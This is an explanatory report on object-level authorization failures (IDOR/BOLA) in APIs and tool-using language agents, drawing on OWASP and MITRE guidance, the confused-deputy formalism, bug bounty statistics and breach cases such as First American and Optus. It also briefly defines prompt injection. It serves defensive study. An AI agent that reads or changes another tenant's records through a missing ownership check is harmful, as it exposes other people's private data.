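# Object-level authorization failures in tool-using language agents

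## What is an object-level authorization failure, and where does an agent meet one?

An object-level authorization failure happens when a computer system checks that a caller is logged in but not that the caller is allowed to use the record they request. For example, someone signs in to a shop's website with an ordinary account, requests a stranger's order, and gets it. This old and common fault has ranked first on the best-known list of risks to application programming interfaces (APIs) since the list's first edition in 2019. An API is a channel through which one program requests data or actions from another.

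Language agents now send requests through the same channels. An agent here is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. When the model puts an order number in a request, protecting other customers' data depends on checking whether the user may access that order, a check that web developers were already leaving out in 2000.

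### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who the caller is, usually with a password or a token from an earlier login, while authorization determines what that caller may do. A system can authenticate a caller correctly and still return a record the caller isn't allowed to see. MITRE's *CWE-639*, the entry for this fault in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes the likely attacker as a user who has logged in properly.

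Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A signed-in customer who owns order 1041 asks why a parcel is late. While answering, the agent sends a request containing order number 1042, which belongs to someone else.

Each order here is an object, a stored thing that a program can read or change, as an invoice, a file or an account would be. The numbers 1041 and 1042 are identifiers, the values that requests use to name objects. Each customer is a tenant, a party whose data shares a system with other people's data and must stay separate from it. If the shop rents its support software from a company that serves hundreds of shops, each shop is also a tenant, and the software must keep the shops' data separate as well as the customers'. A request that shows order 1042 to the owner of order 1041 is a tenant crossing, and so is one that lets that customer cancel order 1042 without seeing it.

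Authentication does not stop the request for order 1042, because the customer is logged in. Function-level authorization, the check on whether a caller may use a given kind of operation, does not stop it either, because every customer may look up orders. It would stop a customer's request to a staff-only tool for approving refunds. Only object-level authorization, the check on whether this caller may perform this action on this particular object, can allow the request for order 1041 and refuse the one for 1042. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, attributes the fault to programs that check access to the function but not to the object.

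An authorization decision should take into account the action as well as the caller and the object. A gift recipient might be allowed to track the order but not cancel it, so checking only whether the person is connected with the order would be too loose.

### Two names and a catalog number

Both common names for this fault come from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, a largely volunteer community that publishes free security guidance. The older name is insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Insecure Direct Object Reference* (2007) defined it as a developer exposing a reference to an internal object, such as a database key or a filename. An attacker can then change the reference to reach other objects unless an access check prevents it. The entry's main example is an internet bank that uses account numbers directly in its web pages. Protection against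 SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, wouldn't help the bank because a request for someone else's account is well-formed.

The entry also describes a real case from 2000, in which a user with a legitimate account on an Australian Taxation Office website replaced their own tax number with those of other companies. The user collected the details of around 17,000 companies without breaking any passwords, then emailed the companies to tell them.

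In 2007, OWASP recommended hiding the references where possible. The server would give each user a private list of numbered choices and translate a choice back into the real key. Where a developer had to expose the real key, OWASP advised a check. In its example, the faulty database query looks up a shopping cart by number alone, and the fix adds one condition, that the cart belongs to this user. That condition is an ownership check, a test in ordinary code that the named object belongs to the person on whose authority the request is made, or that its owner has shared it with them. That person is called the principal, though a principal can also be an organization or a program.

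By 2019 the emphasis had shifted from the exposed reference to the missing authorization check, and the name had changed to reflect this. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019) ranked broken object level authorization, or BOLA, first. It called for an authorization check at every endpoint (an address where an API accepts one kind of request) that receives an object's identifier and acts on the object. It still recommended random, unguessable identifiers as a preference. These make other people's records harder to find but don't control who may access them, so without the check, a caller who learns an identifier some other way can still reach the record.

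OWASP gave two reasons why this simple check is so often missing. First, an API server usually does not keep full track of what the client program is doing, and relies on identifiers sent by the client to decide which objects to fetch. Second, even where a company has built a proper authorization system, a developer can forget to call it in one function among hundreds. OWASP gave BOLA its top score for ease of exploitation, prevalence and technical impact. It listed broken authentication and broken function-level authorization as separate risks, ranked second and fifth.

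OWASP released the stable version of that list on 26 December 2019. A second edition followed in June 2023, and Tech Newsday's *OWASP releases list of Top 10 API security risks* shows BOLA still at the top. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023), citing the release notes, reports that the new edition merged two older entries into one that extends object-level checking to an object's *properties*. For example, a caller might be allowed to see an order but not the fraud score attached to it. Axway (2026), an API software company, still described the 2023 edition as the latest at the start of 2026.

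First place on this list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking reflects what experienced practitioners thought was common and damaging. OWASP made no public call for data for the 2019 edition, though it said it wanted to make one for future editions. Readers who want measured frequencies have to go to bug bounty reports.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered catalog of the kinds of mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. Entry 639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another's record by changing the key that identifies the record. MITRE first published the entry in 2008 and last revised it on 28 October 2026, when it changed the description. The entry also records IDOR's ranking on OWASP's older, more general list for web applications. IDOR ranked fourth as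 its own category in 2007, 2010 and 2013. OWASP then folded it into "broken access control", which ranked fifth in 2017 and first in 2021 and 2025.

Practitioners mostly treat IDOR and BOLA as the same thing. Auth0, which sells login services, describes BOLA as the later name for IDOR. MITRE, however, considers IDOR broader than entry 639, because IDOR also includes the manipulation of file paths. It also suspects that IDOR "can be a part of BOLA", which extends to objects that a request reaches without naming them directly, as when a request for "my team's latest invoice" resolves to the wrong team. According to a note in the entry, the relation needs more research, and the October revision kept that note. The difference matters somewhat in practice for agents, because an agent can ask for an object by description as easily as by number.

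MITRE and OWASP also disagree about how easily automated tools can find the fault. MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective, though it claims only that such analysis can find "some instances". OWASP said in 2007 that these tools cannot really determine which values need an access check before use, and in 2019 that access control is typically not well suited to automated testing. OWASP's view is more accurate. The faulty cart query is ordinary code that would be correct for a product catalog. It is wrong for carts because of a fact about the business, which is that each cart has an owner and should be private from other owners.

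### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes and surrounding software executes. It consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. In the shop, the developers have given the agent a tool that looks up orders and takes one argument, the order number.

The model acts first. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe this step with a formula:

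a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

The model f produces an action a_t at step t from the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr (everything the agent has done and seen so far in the task) and the memory M that it keeps between tasks. In the shop, the action is the name of the lookup tool together with a number. Siu and colleagues represent permissions in a separate graph of who may access what, which is not among the model's inputs. A developer can describe the rules to the model in words, and the model may follow them nearly always, but it generates the number from its input text without looking up anyone's permissions.

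Next, the agent framework (the software around the model) checks the form of the call by confirming that the named tool exists and that the argument is present and is a whole number. Order 1042 passes just as order 1041 does, since both are whole numbers.

The tool, which is ordinary code, then sends a request to the shop's order server. It attaches a credential, a key or token that the server accepts as proof of authority. The server finds the order and returns it. Siu and colleagues call this result an observation. It is added to the trajectory, and the model reads it and writes a reply to the customer. Many products connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that adds a program between the framework and the order server. With MCP, it is still up to the tool's code or the server behind it to check who owns order 1042.

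An ownership check could run in the framework before the tool runs, in the tool itself, or in the server's database query. Wherever it runs, it needs two facts from sources the model does not control: the order's owner, from the database, and the customer's identity, from the login session. Developers can easily get the second one wrong by adding a customer number to the tool's arguments and letting the model fill it in. The check then compares the order's owner with whatever customer the model wrote. An attack scenario in OWASP's 2019 list involves the same mistake in a system without a model. A server for a wearable device takes the user's number from the request, which lets one user alter another's account.

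Instructing the model to look up only the current customer's orders, the most tempting substitute for an authorization check, does not limit which requests the server will grant. MITRE's entry gives a comparable example, in which a web page offers each user a menu of their own invoices. The developer assumes that requests will come from the menu, but the server returns any invoice whose number it receives. An instruction in the agent's prompt, like that menu, affects only which requests are usually made.

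Putting the check as close to the data as possible leaves less time for a change between the check and the agent's use of the data. Siu and colleagues point out that someone might replace a file after an agent verifies who owns it but before the agent uses it. A query that retrieves the order and its owner together leaves no such gap.

### Whose key the tool carries

The credential that the tool attaches in the third step is either a service credential or a delegated credential. A service credential belongs to the application. The shop's developers create it once, and the agent uses it in every conversation. It usually gives access to every customer's orders, because the agent has to serve every customer. A delegated credential is a token that the agent receives when a customer signs in, and it lets the agent act only with that customer's rights.

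OWASP recommends that developers use API keys to identify client applications and projects, not to authenticate users. The shop's service key identifies the support agent to the order server, but not the customer the agent is calling for. Without the customer's identity, the server could not check ownership even if its programmers had written a check. Either the tool or the framework has to perform the check earlier, while the customer's identity is still available, or the tool has to pass that identity to the server in a form the server can trust.

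A delegated credential only identifies the customer to the server. If the server accepts any valid token and then returns whichever order is requested, the customer's own token will fetch order 1042 even if it belongs to someone else. This is the original form of broken object level authorization (BOLA), except that an agent sends the request instead of a browser.

| Credential the tool carries | Ownership check | Result of the request for order 1042 |
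|---|---|---|
| Service credential | None | The server returns the order |
| Service credential | In the tool, using the login session | The tool refuses |
| Delegated credential | None | The server returns the order |
| Delegated credential | In the server | The server refuses |

The credential an agent uses determines where authorization can be checked and how much the agent can access if that check is missing. The default credential setup depends on the framework developers use.

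### The confused deputy

The service-credential case is called the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

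A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks that authority. The compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy saw this as an argument for a different kind of permission, the capability, which combines the name of an object with the right to use it.

A web server with a BOLA fault is also a confused deputy. It can read the whole orders table, though the caller cannot, and it returns any order the caller requests without checking whether the caller may see it. An agent with a service credential adds a second deputy between the caller and the server.

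Siu and colleagues state the condition formally for agents. Let R be the set of permissions in the system, so that a pair (x, y) in R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent takes an action that accesses a target, and

(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In words: the user has no right to the target, the agent has one, and the agent acts. Their example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, the agent may, for administrative work, and the agent answers the question. Put the customer in the place of the employee and order 1042 in the place of the database, and the condition describes the shop.

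But it holds only if the permissions are fine-grained enough. The salary example treats the personnel database as one thing that a person either may or may not open. A shop that recorded permissions this way would have a single entry for "the orders database", and the customer would rightly have access to it because it contains order 1041. The first half of the condition would then be false for every order in the shop, and the request for order 1042 would pass as legitimate. An object-level version needs a separate permission for each order, or a rule that works out the permission from the order's owner. Siu and colleagues use permissions this specific elsewhere in the paper, where user A may open calendar A but not calendar B.

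Their classification of the attack is less convincing. They file it under "source authorization", the requirement that an agent obey only authorized sources, but their formal version seems to confuse authorization with authentication, since it requires only that the source be authenticated. The employee who wants the salaries is logged in and so satisfies it. The request does violate another clause in their definition of a secure action, "data isolation", which allows information to flow only between parties whom R connects.

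Much of the writing on agent security concerns a different problem, prompt injection, in which text placed in material the model reads steers what the model does. Prompt injection works because the agent does not keep instructions separate from the content it is supposed to work on, a failure that Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

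Injection can lead an agent to another tenant's order, but an object-level failure can also happen without it. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection (the kind that arrives in web pages, emails and other outside material) as requiring an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. The confused deputy condition includes neither requirement. The person asking is the authenticated user, and looking up an order may be exactly what the task calls for. The condition does not require intent either. A customer who types 1042 instead of 1041 by mistake meets it if the agent uses the shop's own key and no code checks whether order 1042 belongs to the person who is logged in.

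## What do bug bounty reports show about how these failures happen?

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outside researchers who report flaws in its software. The organization's security team checks each report before accepting it, so bounty records describe confirmed faults in working systems, whereas OWASP's 2019 ranking was based on expert opinion.

The *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations, covers July 2024 to June 2025. In that year, researchers filed 6,016 valid reports labeled IDOR, 29% more than the year before, and earned 23% more for them. Valid reports of "improper access control", a broader label that includes faults involving no particular object, rose 18%. All valid reports on the platform rose only 7%, to about 84,900.

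| Label | Valid reports | Change | Rewards | Change | Rewards per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 6,016 | +29% | $7.6 million | +23% | $1,265 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | $8.8 million | +19% | $1,001 |
| Improper authorization | 1,168 | −9% | $1.0 million | −43% | $823 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | −14% | $8.4 million | −7% | $635 |

The five-year trend is consistent with this. Reports of IDOR rose 116% and reports of improper access control rose 66%. Reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser, rose 10%.

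### Faults, effort and labels

HackerOne concludes from the five-year figures that attackers are concentrating on authorization. But the people filing these reports are paid researchers, and the number of faults they find depends on where and how hard they look. They have a reason to look for IDOR, which pays about twice as much per valid report as cross-site scripting.

HackerOne's own data show that researchers submit fewer valid reports when bounties fall. The company examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before each cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. Some programs may have cut bounties because reports were already falling, which would exaggerate the effect. But software rarely becomes a fifth safer in three months, so much of the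 drop must come from researchers putting in less effort.

Changes in labeling also affect the counts. HackerOne attributes the fall in "improper authorization" reports to researchers and its own staff classifying the same kinds of fault more precisely, often as IDOR or improper access control. Those two categories together gained roughly 2,700 reports over the year, while improper authorization lost about 115. Including losses in two related categories, privilege escalation and improper authentication, the total drop was about 440. Relabeling therefore accounts for at most a sixth of the rise, unless the three shrinking categories would otherwise have grown quickly.

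Rankings are less reliable than growth rates. In an earlier annual list, HackerOne ranked improper access control first, with 13% of valid reports, but only because it had split cross-site scripting, the largest category, into subtypes.

The newest totals from HackerOne (2026) are 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties for July 2025 to June 2026. The company's summary gives a separate figure for flaws in AI systems but not for IDOR or improper access control. Any such figure would be harder to interpret than the 2025 one because AI has made it easier to search for flaws, so IDOR reports could now jump even if the code being tested hasn't changed. In 2025, HackerOne (2025) said in a press release that autonomous agents had submitted just over 560 valid reports, and it still expected the discovery of IDORs at scale to come later. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following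 flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub had split its program into a public and a private scheme by July 2026.

### How Kaur sorted 200 reports

HackerOne's totals count reports by label but don't show what went wrong in each one. To find out, Kaur (2026) read the reports for *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of an API security company, and describes the study as one of the first large empirical analyses of BOLA in disclosed reports.

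From HackerOne's public archive, Kaur took reports labeled IDOR or improper access control that programs had disclosed between January 2021 and January 2026, and kept the 200 with the most upvotes from other users. Of these, 62 were labeled IDOR and 138 were labeled improper access control, the broader category.

A report then had to name a specific object, show access to something belonging to another user, tenant or role, and include at least one technical detail. These requirements removed 78 reports. About 35 of those described a different kind of flaw, about 15 described a login bypass with no object involved, and about 10 described misuse of the researcher's own resources. Most of the rest were too vague or concerned misconfigured systems.

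That left 122 reports, of which 107 received a full classification. The paper does not explain what happened to the other 15. Kaur confirmed 84 of the 107 as BOLA and left 23 unclassified because they fell outside the definition or contained too little evidence.

So only 42% of the original 200 reports were confirmed as BOLA. Kaur concludes that organizations that count labels will considerably overstate how much of this fault they have. Counting labels probably does overstate it, though some vague reports may have described real cases. Multiplying HackerOne's yearly totals by 0.42 would be a mistake, because improper access control made up 69% of Kaur's sample but only 59% of the two labels' combined total on the platform in 2025, and Kaur gives no separate confirmation rate for each label. The IDOR label may be much more reliable than the two labels combined.

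Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the classification. Kaur first classified 16 reports by hand and revised the unclear definitions. The model then filled in a fixed form for each report using those definitions, and human reviewers could overrule it on cases that it had marked as uncertain or that they had flagged. As a check, Kaur classified 20 reports without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on the family of fault in 17.

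Agreement on 17 out of 20 is encouraging but imprecise. Kaur's method for the study's other percentages would put the underlying agreement rate between about 64% and 95%. The human coder had also designed the categories, so the test shows that the model can follow Kaur's definitions, but not that two outsiders would apply them the same way, which is harder to show. All three disagreements were about which of the two largest families applied, which matters for the study's main result.

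Of the 84 confirmed reports in the sample, 21 have a low confidence rating because they imply access to someone else's object without demonstrating it.

### Six families of fault

Kaur assigns each confirmed report to the one family that best describes why authorization failed. The intervals in the table show which true shares would be reasonably consistent with the sample if it had been drawn at random. Kaur selected the reports by popularity, so the real uncertainty is larger.

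| Family | Reports | Share (95% interval) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 35 | 41.7% (31.7–52.4%) | A caller changes someone else's object |
| Direct reference | 31 | 36.9% (27.4–47.6%) | A caller reads someone else's object using an identifier they know or can easily predict |
| Tenant isolation | 7 | 8.3% (3.8–16.5%) | A caller reaches an object belonging to another organization |
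| Workflow-context | 5 | 6.0% (2.2–13.5%) | Authorization fails because the object's state has changed |
| Chained disclosure | 4 | 4.8% (1.5–12.0%) | One part of the system leaks an identifier and another accepts it without checking ownership |
| Object rebinding | 2 | 2.4% (0.1–8.8%) | The server lets the caller state who owns the object |

In the online shop, a customer exploits a direct reference fault by reading a stranger's order and an action-level fault by cancelling it. The file-sharing software Nextcloud, for example, had a direct reference fault that exposed other users' out-of-office details. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had an action-level fault that let one user delete another's account.

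Kaur's tenant isolation category covers only failures that cross boundaries between organizations, such as two shops that rent the same support software. If a customer opens another customer's order in the same shop, Kaur counts the failure as direct reference, although it also crosses between tenants in the broader sense. The share of failures that crossed from one customer's data to another's is therefore far larger than the 8.3% in the tenant isolation category. One of the category's seven cases was a fault in HackerOne's own platform that exposed other organizations' private bug reports.

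Workflow-context faults are harder to notice because they occur only when an object is in a particular state. The same request would be denied on an ordinary object. In a case at Shopify, an e-commerce company, staff could still see a customer's personal information after the business had removed that customer. Kaur traces faults like this to systems that decide on access when they grant it, but not again when the object is archived or transferred or a person's role ends.

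In chained disclosure, one part of a system reveals an identifier that the caller should not have, for instance in a preview or a list, and another part returns the object without checking who owns it. Kaur places the authorization failure in the second part and treats the leak as what makes it exploitable.

Object rebinding differs from all of these because the server may well check ownership, but the check uses an owner's name taken from the request, as in OWASP's wearable-device scenario. One of Kaur's two examples, in software for the Cosmos family of blockchains, let someone transfer money out of another person's account.

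Kaur writes that the families reflect the condition that enabled the failure, regardless of the kind of operation, yet the two largest differ only in whether the operation reads or changes the object. Both involve the same mistake, a missing object-level check, and together they account for 66 of the 84 reports, or 78.6%. This combined figure is more useful as evidence about causes than either share alone. Most of the reported failures needed no leaked identifier, unusual object state or forged owner.

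### What callers could do, and to whom

Kaur separately recorded the main unauthorized action in each report. In 44 of the 84 reports (52.4%), the action was reading data. In 39 (46.4%), it was modifying an object, deleting one or triggering a process such as a payment. In the remaining report, it was only confirming that objects existed. Deletions made up 15.5% of reports, and Kaur points out that monitoring designed for data theft is unlikely to detect them.

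A common API test uses two accounts and checks whether one can read the other's data. This test can miss action-level faults, such as when a user can't view another user's order but can cancel it. In e-commerce, which here includes ride-hailing services, 8 of 13 reports involved action-level faults, including manipulated bids and ratings and forced acceptance of trips.

Kaur also argues that OWASP's guidance pays too little attention to changes, but the evidence is mixed. The guidance has no advice specific to changing or deleting objects, but two of the three attack scenarios in OWASP's 2023 edition, as Kaur lists them, involve a change. One is controlling someone else's vehicle, and the other is deleting someone else's reports.

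Most failures (72, or 85.7%; interval 76.5–91.8%) were horizontal, meaning the caller reached an object belonging to someone at the same level of privilege. Another 10 (11.9%) were vertical, meaning an ordinary user reached an object belonging to an administrator or another more privileged user. In one of these, a standard Nextcloud user could delete an administrator's external storage settings.

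Kaur excluded failures of function-level authorization, which vertical cases resemble. In every vertical case in the sample, the caller's role was allowed to use the operation, but the check on the particular object was missing.

The organizations that received the reports rated 35.7% of the confirmed ones high or critical in severity, and the median rating was medium. Action-level faults made up a larger share of the high ratings than of the whole sample. Kaur did not adjust the organizations' ratings to a common standard.

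### Identifiers

The identifier's format is known in only 51 of the 84 cases. In 31 of these (60.8%), it was a sequential integer, like the shop's order numbers. The other 20 used usernames, email addresses, random identifiers or encoded values.

Those 20 cases are enough to show that avoiding sequential identifiers does not remove the fault. Some systems used identifiers that looked opaque but were just encoded sequential numbers, so the encoding gave little protection. Two reports involved UUIDs, which are long random values that a caller could not realistically guess. Kaur says callers in such cases got the values from other API responses.

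The figures do not confirm Kaur's claim that predictable identifiers are the riskiest design choice. If about 60% of all the APIs that researchers tested used sequential integers, we would expect this result even if the format made no difference. Measuring the added risk would require knowing how common each format is among APIs without the fault. Predictable numbers do make other people's objects easier to find, but only 19 reports (22.6%) described attacks that worked through sequential numbers.

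Kaur attributes the 33 unknown identifier formats to programs that publish little detail. If those programs also tend to prefer random identifiers, sequential integers are overrepresented among the cases with a known format.

### Which family is larger?

The abstract of Kaur's paper highlights the 41.7% share for action-level faults, which outnumber direct-reference faults by four reports, 35 to 31. If each of these 66 reports were equally likely to fall in either family, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time.

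Kaur's own reweighting also reverses the order. Some programs publish far more than others: HackerOne's program about its own platform supplied 13 of the 84 reports, and the US Department of Defense supplied nine. To see how much this mattered, Kaur gave each report a weight of one divided by the number of reports from its program. The weighted share of a family f is then

share(f) = (1/P) × Σ_p (n_{p,f} / n_p),

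where P is the number of programs, n_p is the number of reports from program p, and n_{p,f} is the number of those in family f. In words, Kaur worked out the family's share within each program and then averaged across programs, so that a program with one report counted as much as HackerOne with 13.

HackerOne's reports, which were disproportionately action-level, made up 15.5% of the sample before reweighting and about 3.5% afterwards. Reweighting reduced the action-level share to 32.4%. Direct reference became the largest category, although its share rose only slightly, from 36.9% to 37.5%. The share of workflow-context faults rose from 6.0% to 10.6%, which suggests that they are spread across more programs than the raw count implies.

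The reweighted order is no more reliable than the original. Seventeen programs contributed a single report each, and after reweighting those 17 reports carry about three-fifths of the total weight. Reclassifying two or three of them could reverse the order again, and the model's and the human coder's labels differed at the boundary between these two families. Kaur sensibly calls the families co-dominant. Their combined share is more reliable, at 78.6% before reweighting and 69.9% after.

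### What the reports leave out

HackerOne's totals and Kaur's sample count the flaws that someone found, but not the APIs researchers examined, the objects and operations those APIs offered, or the searches that found nothing. Neither therefore gives a rate of flaws per API. Reports could rise even as APIs become safer, if researchers are testing many more of them. Similarly, a sector with many reports may have invited more testing.

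Most valid reports never become public. Programs decide whether to disclose each report, usually after fixing the flaw. Kaur's 200 reports from five years included 62 labeled IDOR, while HackerOne counted 6,016 valid IDOR reports in a single year. Some programs are entirely private. On another bounty platform, YesWeHack, only 9% of programs were public, and these produced 35% of its reports (YesWeHack, 2026). The number of open valid reports on HackerOne grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, so recent flaws are especially likely to be missing from public reports if organizations wait for a fix before disclosing.

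Sorting by upvotes introduces another bias, which Kaur does not list as a limitation. Users probably upvote surprising, instructive or severe reports, and a routine missing check on an obscure record may attract few votes. The sample could therefore contain too many unusual faults, which would make the combined share of the two simplest families an underestimate, though nobody has tested this against a random sample.

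Kaur found only one confirmed case in financial services, and expects healthcare and companies' internal APIs to be underrepresented too. In HackerOne's analysis, which includes undisclosed reports, IDORs in financial services led to a complete account takeover in 40% to 70% of cases. HackerOne does not say how many cases this covers, so the percentages are weak evidence about severity, but they do show that financial companies have the fault and that finance is nearly absent from Kaur's sample because of what companies publish. The Department of Defense, by contrast, is overrepresented. All nine government reports came from its program, so they are weak evidence about government systems in general.

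Bounty reports also describe failures that researchers caused on purpose. A customer who mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address is unlikely to file a report. The reports therefore show that a check was missing and what a determined person could do as a result, but not how often normal use returns the wrong record.

### A comparison with published vulnerabilities

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records, which publicly list software flaws, are a separate source of data. Whoever publishes a record can assign it one or more weaknesses from MITRE's catalog, including entry 639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. Entry 639 ranked 24th in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from 30th the year before. The broader entry "Missing Authorization" rose from ninth to fourth.

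MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains the ranking, which draws on 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025, nearly the same period as HackerOne's figures. The score of a weakness X is

Score(X) = Fr(X) × Sv(X) × 100.

Fr(X) is the number of records with weakness X and Sv(X) is their average severity, each rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest value in the data to 1 for the highest. A common but mild weakness can therefore rank below a rarer, more severe one.

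The rise to 24th agrees with HackerOne's trend, but labeling again explains part of it. Before 2025, MITRE converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but in 2025 it used the labels publishers had assigned. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) warns that publishers label differently, and reports that the share of records labeled by their own publishers rose from 53% to 67% in a year. Publishers can also reasonably label a missing ownership check "Missing Authorization", so the rank of entry 639 alone probably understates the problem.

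Raw counts are even less dependable. GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 5,253 vulnerabilities to MITRE's entry 639, while another database, CVE Logic, lists 1,784. Individual records are more informative. One from September 2026 concerns SQLBot, which checked that a user belonged to a workspace but not that a dashboard in it was theirs, so members could alter each other's private dashboards. This shows how a system can separate organizations but not the users within them. The flaw would fit Kaur's action-level family.

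In MITRE's 2025 data, none of the flaws under CWE-639, which covers missing ownership checks, appeared in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection. This is poor evidence that attackers ignore missing ownership checks, because CVE records mainly cover products that many organizations install. A missing check in one company's own online service usually receives no CVE number, even after someone has used it to take customers' data.

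## What do API breaches show about their scale and causes?

Regulators, courts and journalists have documented four failures in companies' own online services in enough detail to compare them. They involve a title insurer, a phone company, a hiring chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner.

News reports about API breaches often confuse the number of records the system would have given to an unauthorized person (*reachable* records) with the number such a person is known to have obtained (*taken* records). The first number depends mostly on the size of the company's database. The second depends on who found the flaw and how long the company kept its logs, so it is usually a minimum.

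CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, similarly distinguishes a "data leak", which is unintentional exposure, from a "data breach", in which a malicious actor obtains the data. But it lists the insurer's case as a breach of more than 800 million files, which is the number that could be reached.

| Case | Reachable | Known to have been taken | How long the flaw lasted | Who found it |
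|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American, 2019 | About 885 million files | More than 350,000 documents in 11 months | Five years | The company's own testers, then a property developer |
| Optus, 2022 | Data on about 9.5 million people | Data on millions of people | About four years | An attacker |
| McHire, 2025 | 64 million job-application chats | Five records, viewed by researchers | Unknown | Two security researchers |
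| DJI Romo, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners | None known | Unknown | An owner |

### First American: 885 million files and no login

First American insures property buyers and lenders against defects in ownership, and it collects bank statements, tax records and Social Security numbers to do so. Its employees sent customers web links to documents. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021), a law firm's summary of a regulator's order, explains that some links needed no password. Each link contained a document number, and because of a flaw introduced in 2014, changing the number brought up someone else's document.

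Ben Shoval, a property developer, noticed the flaw and struggled to get a response from the company. He contacted the journalist Brian Krebs, who confirmed the flaw and reported in KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that about 885 million files were exposed. The document numbers seemed to be sequential.

In this case, the server did not require callers to log in or check whether they owned the documents they requested. Without a login, it had no identity to compare with a document's owner. Adding a login but no ownership check would still have exposed the documents to anyone with an account.

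The figure of 885 million matches the highest document numbers that Krebs saw, but far fewer files may have contained private information. Employees were supposed to tag sensitive documents by hand, and a 2018 internal analysis found that tens of millions of sensitive images might be missing the tag.

The number of documents taken is even less certain. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) quotes New York's financial regulator, which found that automated programs had accessed more than 350,000 documents without authorization, about one in 2,500 of those that could be reached. First American said its investigation had identified only 32 consumers whose private information was likely accessed. Both figures could be correct, since many of the documents may have held nothing private and one person can appear in many documents.

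But 32 should be treated as a minimum, because the investigation relied on logs from June 2018 onward, which covered only 11 months of a five-year flaw. The number is also surprisingly low for those 11 months. If 10 million of the 885 million files were sensitive and the programs had collected files at random, they would have obtained about 4,000 sensitive ones. The programs probably did not collect at random, though, since search engines had stored copies of some documents and may account for part of the traffic.

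First American's testers had found the flaw by January 2019 and rated it a medium risk. Someone then apparently entered it in the tracking system as low risk, which gave the company 90 days to fix it instead of 45. The company missed the longer deadline, and the flaw was still there on 24 May, 133 days after the testers' report.

The US securities regulator fined First American $487,616 because the executives who made public statements about the leak had not been told of the earlier finding (SEC, 2021). New York's regulator fined the company $1 million for breaking state cybersecurity rules (ALTA, *First American Reaches Cybersecurity Settlement With New York*, 2023). The two fines together equal about two hours of the company's 2019 revenue.

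### Optus: a forgotten API

In September 2022, an attacker obtained customer data from the Australian phone company Optus through an unused API. According to TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, Optus had built the API to let customers see their own information. CPO Magazine reports that requests identified customers by a number in the web address, and that the API returned customers' details without authentication.

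Early reports described the Optus API as having no access control. The telecommunications regulator, ACMA, has since sued Optus over the breach, which it dates to 17–20 September. According to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, ACMA alleges that Optus had a control but accidentally weakened it with a code change. It is unclear from public accounts whether this control was meant to check who the caller was, which customer's record the caller could open, or both. Optus is therefore a poor example of BOLA alone, although its API clearly failed to limit callers to their own records.

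Cyber Daily's *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack* (2024) quotes the regulator's claim that the error went undetected for four years before the breach. But iTnews reports that Optus had found the same error on its main website in August 2021 and had not fixed it in the unused API on a subdomain. ACMA alleges that Optus missed at least three chances to notice the error. Optus took the API offline on 21 September 2022.

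The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, says that the attacker in the Optus breach accessed millions of people's personal information, including passport and driver's license numbers, and that some of it appeared on the dark web. The OAIC alleges that Optus failed to protect the personal information of about 9.5 million people. That figure better indicates how many people's data the attacker could reach than how much the attacker took. By June 2024, Optus had reimbursed 20,071 current and former customers for replacing identity documents.

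Optus confirmed the coding error but said it would contest ACMA's case. It also disputes the number of violations, which ACMA puts at 3.6 million, according to iTnews' *Optus reins in speculation of data breach penalty size*. The company also faces a class action. The privacy regulator sued in August 2025, and iTnews' *Optus to answer privacy court case stemming from 2022 data breach* again describes the API as unauthenticated.

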